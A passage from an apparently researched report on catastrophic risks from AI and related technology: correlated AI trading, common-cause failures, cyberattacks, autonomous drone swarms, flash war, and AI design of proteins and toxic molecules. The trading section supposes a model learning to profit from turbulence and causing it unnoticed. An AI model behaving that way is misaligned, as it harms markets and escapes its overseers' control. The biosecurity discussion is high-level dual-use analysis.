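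Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading after a sudden price move, which was prudent for each firm but left some shares with almost no buyers. Some trades went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000. By 3 p.m. most prices were back near their earlier levels, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 level.

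The five-second pause helped because it stopped everyone in that market at once, whereas firms that withdrew one by one made matters worse. Regulators later required all US exchanges to pause trading in a share at the same time. Pauses can also backfire. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 percent fall, and investors rushed to sell before the limit was reached. The authorities suspended the rule within a week.

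The Chicago exchange disputed the official account that the fund's order caused the crash. The 2010 findings also do not mention Navinder Sarao, a London trader who pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel. US prosecutors said his orders contributed to the imbalance on the day of the crash.

### AI trading systems that behave alike

Trading firms have added machine-learning models since 2010, mostly to assist rule-based programs. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England judged that autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be widespread. The Bank was concerned that many firms might come to rely on the same few models or data sets, or on very similar designs, and so hold the same investments and sell them at the same time. Each firm could manage its own risk competently and still ignore how its sales affect everyone else.

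The same committee raised the possibility that a model might learn that it profits from turbulent markets and start trading in ways that make turbulence more likely, without its managers intending or noticing it. But the committee also said AI could calm markets, because firms that measure their risks better are less likely to have to sell in a hurry, and more customised portfolios could make investors less alike.

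Experiments give some support to both sides. Economists gave language models classic tests of herding and found that the models relied mainly on their private information and followed the crowd less than people do. But the models could be made to herd when the experimenters guided them to maximise profit, which is roughly what a trading firm would ask of them.

Regulators have little data from real markets. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, surveyed its members for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Few respondents collected any information on whether AI was making market participants' behaviour more correlated.

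Central banks have since turned to simulation. According to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and said it would test for herding that could amplify sell-offs. It is also a partner in the Bank for International Settlements' *Project Logos* (2026), which puts language models in charge of portfolios in an artificial market and was still under way in June 2026. That month Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her speech *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms were using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. She asked whether markets would need something like the existing trading pauses to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused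 a meltdown.

The warnings continued in November. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported the view of Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's financial policy committee, that autonomous trading agents could also collude and threaten the supply of ready buyers and sellers. *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, spoke of herd-like behaviour too. It adds that 87 percent of contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a risk to the financial system, but the worries it lists are cyberattacks, the financing of AI companies and a fall in their earnings, rather than trading by machines. Human traders seem less concerned. Those in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected to keep their jobs for a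 while, partly because of the danger of rogue agents. The mechanism the authorities describe is therefore plausible, but this kind of trading has barely begun.

### Backups that fail together

Engineers guard against failure by adding backups, which are most valuable when they fail independently. A common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly independent systems fail for the same reason, such as a flood that reaches every pump in a building. In 1975 Karl Fleming, an American reactor engineer, proposed the beta-factor model, a simple way to include such failures in calculations.

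Let Q be the probability that one backup fails when needed, and let β (beta) be the share of those failures that come from a cause common to all the backups. For three backups, the probability that all fail together is approximately

P = [(1 − β)Q]³ + βQ

The first term is the probability that all three backups fail separately at the same time, and the second is the probability that a shared cause makes them all fail. If each backup fails 1 percent of the time and nothing is shared, all three fail together once in a million demands. If 10 percent of failures have a shared cause, the first term is still less than one in a million, but the second is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand, so the system fails about a thousand times as often as it would if nothing were shared.

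| Backups, each failing 1% of the time | No shared causes | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 925 |
| Three | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Four | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If beta, the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause, is 10 percent, a fourth backup adds almost no safety, while reducing beta to 1 percent makes the system about ten times safer. The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every backup. Later models allow for causes that disable only some of them.

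Engineers often use betas of between 1 and 10 percent for hardware. For software faults in identical copies, beta is close to 100 percent, since an input that makes one copy fail makes them all fail, so three copies are no better than one. Having different people write each version helps less than one might hope. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Learned models may have a similar problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

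The largest recent common-cause failure involved an ordinary programming mistake rather than AI. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers an update that referred to a 21st input, but the software supplied only 20. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The airline Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

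Fewer than 1 percent of the world's Windows computers crashed, but the damage was great because airlines, hospitals and banks had bought the same product, and a spare computer was no use if it ran that product too. They had installed it for protection, which is the pattern Perrow warned about. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages, so that a fault should show up on a few machines before it reaches the rest.

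AI could add shared components of this kind. Most financial firms get their most powerful models from outside suppliers. The Bank of England warned that if one or more widely used models went down, many firms might be unable to make urgent payments.

### Malicious code

An attacker can also exploit what systems have in common, for example with the adaptable narrow-AI virus that Turchin and Denkenberger saw as a possible global catastrophe. They thought a state might build such a virus to damage one enemy's infrastructure, and that it might then spread around the world, perhaps by accident. They expected the danger to depend on how many machines the virus reached and how much harm each machine could do. A virus in the control systems of nuclear weapons would not need to reach many machines to be catastrophic.

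Malicious code has already spread rapidly between countries without any AI. In June 2017, NotPetya, which the US and British governments attribute to the Russian military, struck businesses and public bodies in Ukraine. Within hours it had spread to companies in many other countries, including the Russian state oil company Rosneft. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk, which carried close to a fifth of the world's container trade, had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took about ten days. It was helped by one intact copy of essential network data in Ghana, which had survived because a power cut had disconnected the office there.

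NotPetya supports the claim that a cyberweapon can escape its makers' control, but not the claim that one could cause mass death. It destroyed data and caused financial losses, and nobody has tied a large number of deaths to it. Turchin and Denkenberger noted that people could switch off the most vulnerable systems, and that antivirus companies could prepare if such viruses appeared gradually. They were more worried about a sudden breakthrough or a synchronised attack.

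Their focus on narrow AI is out of date. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest for machines that find and repair software flaws, and all the finalists were specialised systems. The finalists in its 2025 contest combined such tools with general-purpose language models. By June 2026 Breeden was citing the UK AI Security Institute's judgement that AI's cyber capabilities had undergone a "step change". The institute based this on its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. General-purpose models have overtaken specialised systems in this work, so the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks now comes mainly from them.

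These models also help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Breeden worried about speed, because banks, software suppliers, energy companies and telecoms operators all have to install repairs quickly, and a hurried repair can cause an outage, as CrowdStrike's update did. She said open-source models might be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

### Whether a spreading failure could kill a million people

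Whether an outage kills many people depends mainly on how long it lasts. Power outages matter most because water, hospitals, fuel and food distribution all rely on electricity.

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. Power lines in Ohio had touched overgrown trees, and a software fault had disabled the alarms in a control room, so the operators there did not know their network was failing. Most customers had power again within two days. Researchers later attributed about 90 deaths in New York City to the blackout. In April 2025 almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds, and grid operators had restored nearly all of it by the next morning.

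Recovery is usually this fast because automatic switches disconnect lines and generators before they are damaged. Those disconnections help a blackout spread, but they leave most of the equipment ready to restart. People can also sometimes bypass the computers. When a cyberattack cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers went to the substations and restored power by hand within six hours.

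After Hurricane Maria destroyed electrical equipment in Puerto Rico in September 2017, some residents waited almost a year for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the following February, in a population of about 3.3 million. At that rate, more than a billion people would have to lose power for months before a million died. This comparison is rough, because the storm caused some of the deaths directly, which makes the rate too high for a blackout alone. But Puerto Rico also received food, fuel and repair crews from outside, and several continents without power could not count on that help.

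William Graham, who chaired a US commission on electromagnetic attacks, was far more pessimistic. He told Congress in 2008 that a long nationwide loss of electricity might leave only about a tenth of the population alive. No historical case supports a death toll that high, and his scenario involved widespread physical damage. Software failures seldom cause such damage, but an attack designed to cause it could. Manufacturers can take two years or more to deliver a replacement for a large transformer.

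Hospitals have lost the use of their computers many times. The CrowdStrike outage disrupted 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals in one study. After the WannaCry virus hit the English health service in 2017, researchers found no significant rise in deaths. A study of ransomware attacks on American hospitals did find one, and estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Staff can work on paper for a while, and ambulances can take patients elsewhere if neighbouring hospitals are still working.

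The evidence on food is thinner. A cyberattack in 2021 closed plants that processed about a fifth of American beef, and they reopened within days. World grain stocks cover several months of consumption, but shops hold only a few days' supply of many foods, so the stocks would be of little help to a city if fuel, refrigeration and payments all failed together. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that industries are losing the ability to operate without computers, so past recoveries may be a poor guide. Each of these recoveries also took place while most of the world was working normally. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call inferring future risks only from past experience "the Lucretius problem".

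A software failure or virus would be very unlikely to kill a million people by itself. It would have to disable electricity across several regions for months, which probably means destroying equipment faster than manufacturers could replace it. A shorter outage would be more dangerous during a war or a pandemic, when hospitals are already full and repair crews and outside help are harder to find.

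## Autonomous weapons used in large numbers

Armed drones kill people directly, whereas a computer virus or a faulty update kills mainly by disabling things people depend on, such as hospitals and power grids. If drones had enough AI on board, a handful of people might be able to launch thousands of them. Some researchers want governments to treat such a force as a weapon of mass destruction, in the same class as nuclear weapons.

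### What AI does in an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navigation software can keep an autonomous drone on course without a satellite signal by comparing the ground below with stored images. Recognition software labels objects in the camera's video, and selection software chooses which of them, if any, to attack. In a group of drones, coordination software shares what each drone detects with the others and adjusts their movements.

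*Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for the US Air Force, calls a group of drones a swarm only if its members change their behaviour in response to messages from one another. Kallenborn uses the term "drones en masse" if people coordinate the drones or program every flight in advance. By that definition, the hundreds of drones Russia may send against Ukraine in one night are mostly not a swarm.

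Weapons that choose their own targets are not new. Maas and colleagues cite a 2017 survey that found 49 deployed weapon systems able to engage targets without an operator's involvement. Some of the best known are automatic guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. They stay where people put them and fire at targets that are rarely civilian.

Mobile attack drones have mostly needed pilots, which limits how many an army can use at once. A pilot normally flies one drone at a time, so flying ten thousand drones would take about ten thousand trained people. Kallenborn considers one pilot per drone infeasible for a force of tens or hundreds of thousands of drones. Even if people only approved each shot, they would have to follow video from far more cameras than anyone can watch. He cites a 2017 study by RAND, an American research organisation, in which about a third of the air force drone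 operators in the focus group showed signs of burnout. If software selects the targets, the number of weapons one person can use depends on how many they can obtain.

### The argument that swarms are weapons of mass destruction

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones use facial recognition to find and kill people. It had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who created the film, said such weapons would automatically become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want".

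Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, made the case at length in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*. His test for a weapon of mass destruction is whether one person can use it to kill many people without the support of something like an army. Small anti-personnel drones that select their own targets would meet this test, while rifles and tanks do not, because the deaths they cause rise roughly in line with the number of people fighting.

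Aguirre also thinks governments would be more willing to use such drones than nuclear weapons. The drones would leave buildings standing and the land habitable, so an attacker could occupy the territory. They could also distinguish between people, which might allow a responsible commander to spare children and the wounded but could also allow a government to single out an ethnic group. Like Aguirre, Kallenborn fears that some states would want the weapons for genocide.

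Kallenborn considers three features that set weapons of mass destruction apart from other weapons: the amount of harm they cause, the moral objection to weapons that cannot spare civilians, and unusual ways of causing injury, such as disease or radiation. Drones lack the third because they use ordinary bullets and explosives. But he concludes that armed, fully autonomous swarms have the other two, and that these are enough to make them weapons of mass destruction.

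He argues that a force of drones can grow until the harm it could do passes any threshold. In an article for the Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, he notes that Intel flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. Those drones were unarmed, and he concedes that few real cases show how much harm a swarm could do.

The point about growth is weaker than it looks, because ten thousand of almost any weapon would pass a threshold for mass killing. Kallenborn himself rejects definitions based only on effects because they would cover any large explosive. Aguirre's test is more useful because it depends on the number of people needed, which is what AI would change. Ten thousand drones with ten thousand pilots would fail his test, however many people they killed.

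### A published estimate of the cost

Aguirre supported his argument with some simple arithmetic. He supposed that factories could one day mass-produce the drones for $100 each, that half of them would succeed, and that delivery would double the cost. That comes to $400 per casualty, or $40 million for 100,000 casualties. (Aguirre wrote of deaths. Maas and colleagues, who repeat the sum, write of casualties, which can include the wounded.)

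Maas and colleagues compare the result with published estimates for nuclear weapons, whose exact costs are secret.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Hypothetical drones for 100,000 casualties | $40 million |
| US B61 nuclear bomb | $4.9 million |
| B-52H bomber, able to carry 20 such bombs | $42 million |
| US Minuteman III missile without warheads | $33.5 million |
| The same missile with three warheads | $48.5 million |
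| North Korean nuclear warhead | $18 million to $53 million |

They conclude that drones might look less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. Aguirre thought drones would be about as cost-effective to make and use, and far cheaper to develop. Both could be right, because the nuclear prices exclude most of the cost of the research and the plants that make fissile material. A state that already has these would pay only for another bomb, but a state without them would have to develop them first.

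The drone figure is much less certain than the nuclear ones. It is the price of a weapon nobody has produced. Aguirre assumed the 50 percent success rate rather than deriving it from tests or combat, and he did not specify what defences the drones would face. Even if the estimate were correct, 100,000 deaths would be a tenth of the threshold for a global catastrophe. Maas and colleagues accept that autonomous weapons could one day cause mass casualties in a city, but consider a global catastrophe unlikely in the near term.

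### Objections to the argument

Very small drones carry little and soon run out of power. Maas and colleagues expect insect-sized drones, which some writers have imagined in clouds of billions, to be useful for little beyond reconnaissance. Larger drones can carry more explosive, but they cost more and are easier to shoot down. AI makes this tradeoff harder. Developers interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* said that a more capable onboard computer weighs more and draws more power, leaving less for range and payload.

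People can also defend against drones in many more ways than against a nuclear explosion. Kallenborn lists machine guns, lasers, microwaves, jamming, false data, nets and other drones, and cites a count of 537 anti-drone systems on the market. He warns that some were unproven and that each works only against certain drone designs.

These defences are the main reason Kallenborn expects swarms to be a poor strategic deterrent. A threat of retaliation deters only if the other side believes it will work, and an enemy might hope to shoot down most of a swarm or disable all of it electronically. Nuclear weapons are far more dependable. Kallenborn still thinks swarms would be highly effective at killing unprotected people. Elsewhere he has compared their potential destructiveness with that of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs, but not with that of most later nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues infer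 that armed forces might supplement their nuclear weapons with swarms but would not replace them.

It is less clear how easily anyone could build such a force in secret. Aguirre argues that drones are harder to detect than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Maas and colleagues doubt that a terrorist group could prepare a global attack unnoticed, and Kallenborn adds that a swarm in flight is easy to notice. Secrecy would matter less to a state that was already making drones openly for a war, since the same factories could also supply such a force.

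Turchin and Denkenberger argued that swarms of killer drones could become a global catastrophic risk as drones grew cheaper, and that a mistaken command to an autonomous army could do similar damage, but they thought widespread instability was more likely. According to Maas and colleagues, Turchin has since argued that swarms could cause a catastrophe only if more advanced AI arrived late, drones became extremely cheap (perhaps less than a dollar each), defences lagged behind, and armed forces adopted swarms as a strategic offensive weapon. Even then, he thought swarms were unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, though they might contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a long world war.

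### Whether anyone could make enough drones

Maas and colleagues also doubted that industry could supply enough weapons. They cited a 2019 forecast by Jane's, a defence information company, that the world's armed forces would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. But consumers bought around 5 million drones in 2020, and forecasters expected that to reach 9.6 million a year by 2030. Maas and colleagues wrote that attacks on the scale of a global catastrophe "could come into range" if all of that commercial capacity went into autonomous weapons.

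In July 2026 President Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed to make 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Plans to Double Drone Production to 20M Per Year*). At 10 million a year, Ukraine takes about three days to make as many drones as Jane's expected the world's armed forces to buy in ten years. Its annual output also exceeds the forecast for the world's consumer market in 2030.

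The comparison with Jane's is inexact because armed forces in 2019 mostly bought larger aircraft that they expected to fly many times, whereas many of Ukraine's drones are small and fly only once. Zelensky's total is also a round number and presumably includes unarmed drones. Even so, drone numbers have grown. Ukraine's defence ministry announced in October that its procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026).

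The objection about production, at least as Maas and colleagues framed it, has therefore failed. They allowed that a state facing a major war might expand production quickly, and Ukraine has done so.

Ten million drones a year have caused far fewer than ten million deaths. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said drones carried out about 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Yet in almost five years, all weapons together have killed hundreds of thousands of soldiers across both sides, so most drones evidently kill nobody. Some only carry cameras, others crash or lose their signal, and many hit vehicles or empty positions. Soldiers also dig in, spread out and jam radio links. Civilians could do much less to protect themselves, so the low number of deaths per drone at the front gives only limited reassurance about an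 attack on a city.

### How many of the drones use AI

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of Ukraine's drones that have AI guidance, but the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes one form of it, "last-mile targeting", as common on "first-person-view" (FPV) drones. Many attack drones are FPV models, which pilots steer by watching video from the drone's camera. With last-mile targeting, the pilot marks an object on the screen, and the software keeps the drone heading for it if the radio link fails. Trench Art, a publication that covers the war, dates the large-scale use of AI guidance on FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026.

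This guidance may greatly improve accuracy. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs a company that sells it, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20 to 80 percent, though he called the result preliminary. The pilot still chose the target. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that AI systems typically carry out separate functions, such as recognition or tracking, rather than the entire process of finding and attacking a target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reached a similar conclusion in June 2025.

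Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable many kilometres long, which carries the pilot's commands and cannot be jammed. The share of drones that use cables is a rough minimum for the share that people still fly, since pilots fly many others by radio. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put the cable share at 32 percent for Ukraine and 24 percent for Russia in April, without giving a source. *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the National Guard's share had reached 70 percent by September, up from about a fifth. Cables also let an army overcome jamming without handing decisions to software.

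More than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts told Euromaidan Press early in 2026 that no weapon could yet navigate and then detect, select and attack a target without a pilot, although each ability existed separately. But one developer in the National Guard said both sides already had the capability and did not use it widely. He expected its use to grow over the next 18 months. In September, Amy McAuliffe, a weapons expert at the University of Notre Dame, wrote that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly operate together within a few years (McAuliffe, 2026, *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*).

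Ukraine's output therefore shows that a country can build enough aircraft, but not that a few people could use them all. Most of the aircraft still need pilots. That need could disappear faster than the shortage of aircraft did, because copying piloting software costs almost nothing. Hardware would slow the change somewhat, since each drone needs a suitable processor and a good camera, and armies are reluctant to put expensive parts in a machine they will use once.

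### How well defences work

The war also gives the best available evidence on defences, mostly from Russia's long-range attacks. Russia's main weapon in these attacks is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that flies hundreds of kilometres and explodes on impact. Ukraine's interception rate rose from 80.2 percent in December 2025 to 90 percent in March 2026, according to *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026). One reason was a growing supply of interceptor drones, which a Ukrainian charity says cost it less than $2,000 each. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May.

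Russia responded with faster, jet-powered Shaheds. It launched around 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine's overall interception rate fell. In September, Ukraine shot down 55 percent of the jets (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). By the last week of November, it was shooting down 77 percent of them and stopping 91 percent of other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). Even so, about 255 jets and 70 other drones got past the defences that week.

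These rates come from Ukraine's armed forces, which have reasons to present them favourably. They also concern fairly large aircraft on long flights, which give defenders time to react. Much less is known about small drones at the front. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) adds that Ukraine neutralised more than 43,000 tactical drones that month, but nobody can calculate a rate without the number launched.

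Kallenborn's view that defences make drones an unreliable deterrent fits this record well, since an attacker could not have known in March whether a tenth or nearly half of its newest drones would get through by September. The record gives less reassurance about mass casualties, because Ukraine built these defences over years under attack and few other countries have anything similar.

### Attacks on the wrong people

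Autonomous weapons could also kill large numbers of people by mistake. Kate Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that the software in Ukrainian drones could distinguish a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian. Much of the video available for training came from cheap analogue cameras. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that, in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see.

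Distribution shift is a constant problem outdoors. The Kyiv Independent described a test in western Ukraine in which light rain blurred the camera of a small attack drone. The drone wandered off course for about 20 minutes before it found its practice target, a car. An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. After Ukrainian drones struck Russian airfields in 2025, Russian crews changed the paint on parked aircraft and laid tyres on them to make them look less like the images stored in a drone.

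Better cameras and more training data would solve only part of the problem. Kallenborn points out that software might correctly recognise a rifle but fail to determine whether the person holding it is a soldier or a farmer. A soldier too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, but may look much like one taking cover.

Researchers disagree about whether machines will ever make such judgements well. In 2012 the roboticist Noel Sharkey thought that even limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, might take up to 50 years. Software learned to recognise vehicles sooner than that, but machines still cannot judge context well. Another roboticist, Ronald Arkin, argues that machines might eventually behave better than soldiers, because they feel no fear or anger and can risk holding fire when uncertain. Kallenborn replies that lacking emotion helps only once a machine has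 near-human judgement, and that an army would not want to lose valuable robots through excessive caution.

Until then, the risk to civilians depends heavily on where commanders use the weapons. South Korea has placed automatic gun turrets in the demilitarised zone on its northern border, where almost anyone approaching is likely to be hostile. Kallenborn observes that a similar turret on the Antarctic sea ice would endanger nobody unless someone made it mobile, in which case it might reach a research station. Drones are mobile, so they are harder to confine to places without civilians.

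A large force would also multiply any error. A pilot who mistakes a bus for a troop carrier sends one drone at it, but if every drone runs the same faulty model, all of them could make that mistake. This would be a common-cause failure, and commanders might not discover it until many drones had attacked. The risk is inferred from how software works, not from any known disaster.

There is no well-documented case of a fully autonomous drone killing people because it misidentified them. That is weak evidence of safety, because such weapons are still rare and outsiders can seldom tell how a drone chose its target, since a piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their code. A UN report in 2021 suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating soldiers in Libya without human control, but it remains uncertain whether they were operating autonomously.

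### Flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Defense Department official who worked on its policy for autonomous weapons, popularised the idea of a "flash war" in his book *Army of None* (2018). He took the name from the stock market flash crash of 2010. In a military crisis, one side's autonomous weapons might mistake a patrol for an attack and open fire. The other side's weapons would respond, and the two countries could be fighting before either government had decided to. A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, but Scharre points out that no outside authority can pause the fighting between two armies.

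Aguirre argues that competition would discourage engineers from preventing this by making the weapons predictable. A commander wants to know what a weapon will do, but so does the enemy, who could exploit any fixed rule. Each side would therefore want weapons that are hard for the other to predict. Each would also want weapons that react faster, because one that paused to let a crisis cool might lose. He thinks this would lead to encounters that nobody could foresee and that would happen too quickly for people to stop.

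Kallenborn thinks swarms could make escalation easier to control in one way, because a government can choose its level of force by sending a few drones as a warning or a great many as an attack. That depends on the drones doing what the government intended. He also writes that a swarm that strayed into a neutral country and killed people there might bring that country into the war.

The evidence for flash war is indirect. The flash crash showed that simple programs can produce a violent reaction that none of their owners wanted. The Patriot battery that destroyed an American jet in 2003 showed that an automatic weapon can fire when an officer meant only to ready it. In a wargame that RAND published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. But that was a single game, and no real conflict is known to have started or widened because autonomous weapons reacted to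 each other. The war in Ukraine is a poor test, since the two armies were already fighting and people still choose most of the targets.

The comparison with markets also has limits. Trading programs can buy and sell the same contracts thousands of times in a few seconds, at almost no cost. Drones have to travel to their targets, and each one that explodes has to be replaced. An exchange of fire between two swarms would probably slow down within minutes or hours as they ran out of weapons, unless commanders sent more. The greater danger is that a government would mistake the damage for a deliberate attack and order a larger one in response.

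Aguirre's strongest claim is that even a small increase in the risk of war between nuclear powers would outweigh the soldiers' lives that autonomous weapons might save. He cites estimates that the probability of such a nuclear war over the next few decades is between 0.5 and 20 percent. He calculates that raising that probability by a tenth, for example from 5 to 5.5 percent, would cause between about 500,000 and 150 million expected deaths. He put the number of soldiers' lives at stake in the tens of thousands at most. The war in Ukraine has shown that figure to be too low, but most of his range of expected deaths would still exceed a corrected one. The increase of a tenth is only an illustration. Nobody has measured how much autonomous weapons would raise the risk of nuclear war, or established that they would raise it at all.

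## AI models that design proteins, genomes and chemicals

Unlike an armed drone, the output of an AI model that designs proteins, genomes or chemicals is harmless until somebody makes the molecule. The potential death toll is still higher than for drones, because a disease that spreads from person to person could kill millions without an army to deliver it. O'Prey and Teran's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes an exercise in Munich in February 2025 in which senior leaders responded to a fictional outbreak of an engineered virus. In the scenario, an extremist group had used AI to help create the virus, and 60 million people died. O'Prey and Teran consider such an attack plausible, but the death toll was part of the script, not a forecast.

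Chemical weapons do not multiply or spread from person to person, so chemical design models account for less of the catastrophic risk. These models are still evidence of how easily people could misuse medical software.

### What the models take in and produce

Proteins carry out most of the processes in living cells, and what a protein does depends largely on its shape. Structure-prediction models estimate that shape from the protein's sequence of amino acids, while design models start with a desired shape and propose a sequence. Researchers often want a protein that attaches firmly to a particular target, since it might block an infection or act as a drug. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that, across seven targets, Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo produced proteins that attached between 3 and 300 times more strongly than those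 from earlier design methods.

Genome models learn from DNA much as language models learn from text. By training to predict the letters in DNA sequences, they learn many of the patterns that working genes share. One leading model was trained on about nine trillion letters. Such a model can continue a partial sequence and estimate whether a mutation is likely to damage a gene.

Chemical models take the properties a chemist wants in a drug, such as the ability to attach to a certain protein, and generate the structures of small molecules that might have those properties. Other models then score each candidate, for example on how likely it is to be toxic. Chemists make and test the most promising candidates.

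All of this work depends on knowing what causes harm. Drug companies train models on toxicity data so they can discard molecules that would poison patients, but a model that can rank molecules by toxicity also shows which ones are most dangerous. To prepare vaccines, researchers want to predict how a virus might change to escape people's immunity, and those predictions could also interest someone who wanted a worse virus. Removing all such knowledge would make the models much less useful for medicine.

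### The 2022 drug-discovery experiment

Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of this problem in 2022. Urbina and Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that looks for drugs for rare and communicable diseases. The company had been invited to speak about the misuse of AI at a conference on chemical and biological weapons. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company's software proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including known chemical weapons and many new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than an existing nerve agent.

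The researchers briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on the result. They proposed that developers check users' credentials before giving them access to the models and limit how many molecules each user could generate.

Urbina and his colleagues made none of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that the experiment therefore showed how easily people could redirect the software, but not whether any particular new molecule was toxic. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory "may not be possible in practice". She thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology would readily help people develop weapons.

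### Wider access and a higher ceiling of harm

Most public argument about AI and biological weapons has concerned chatbots. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, introduced the term "biological design tools" and argued that these tools pose different risks from chatbots. Chatbots could make biological weapons accessible to more people by explaining existing knowledge to those who lack it and helping them when an experiment goes wrong. Design tools could raise the ceiling of harm, meaning the worst outcome the most capable groups could cause.

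The argument that design tools could raise the ceiling on harm rests partly on the hypothesis that natural pathogens face an evolutionary trade-off between how easily they spread and how deadly they are. A designer might not face that constraint. Sandbrink thought design tools might eventually enable pathogens much worse than any in nature, but he considered terrorism with such a pathogen improbable because few people have the motive and the work would take great skill.

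He was also concerned that design tools could make the effects of biological weapons more predictable, and so make the weapons more attractive to governments. The United States developed biological weapons in the 1960s but never included them in its war plans, because they had a short shelf life and might have infected its own troops.

Halstead makes a similar distinction in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* and concludes that these tools probably need their own policy response. A rule that stops a chatbot from teaching novices does little to stop a specialist from using these tools to improve a design.

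Sandbrink called the risks he described largely speculative. He did not expect language models and specialised design tools to remain separate, because language models might let people operate the tools in plain English or might become better at design than the tools are.

### Language models that use design tools

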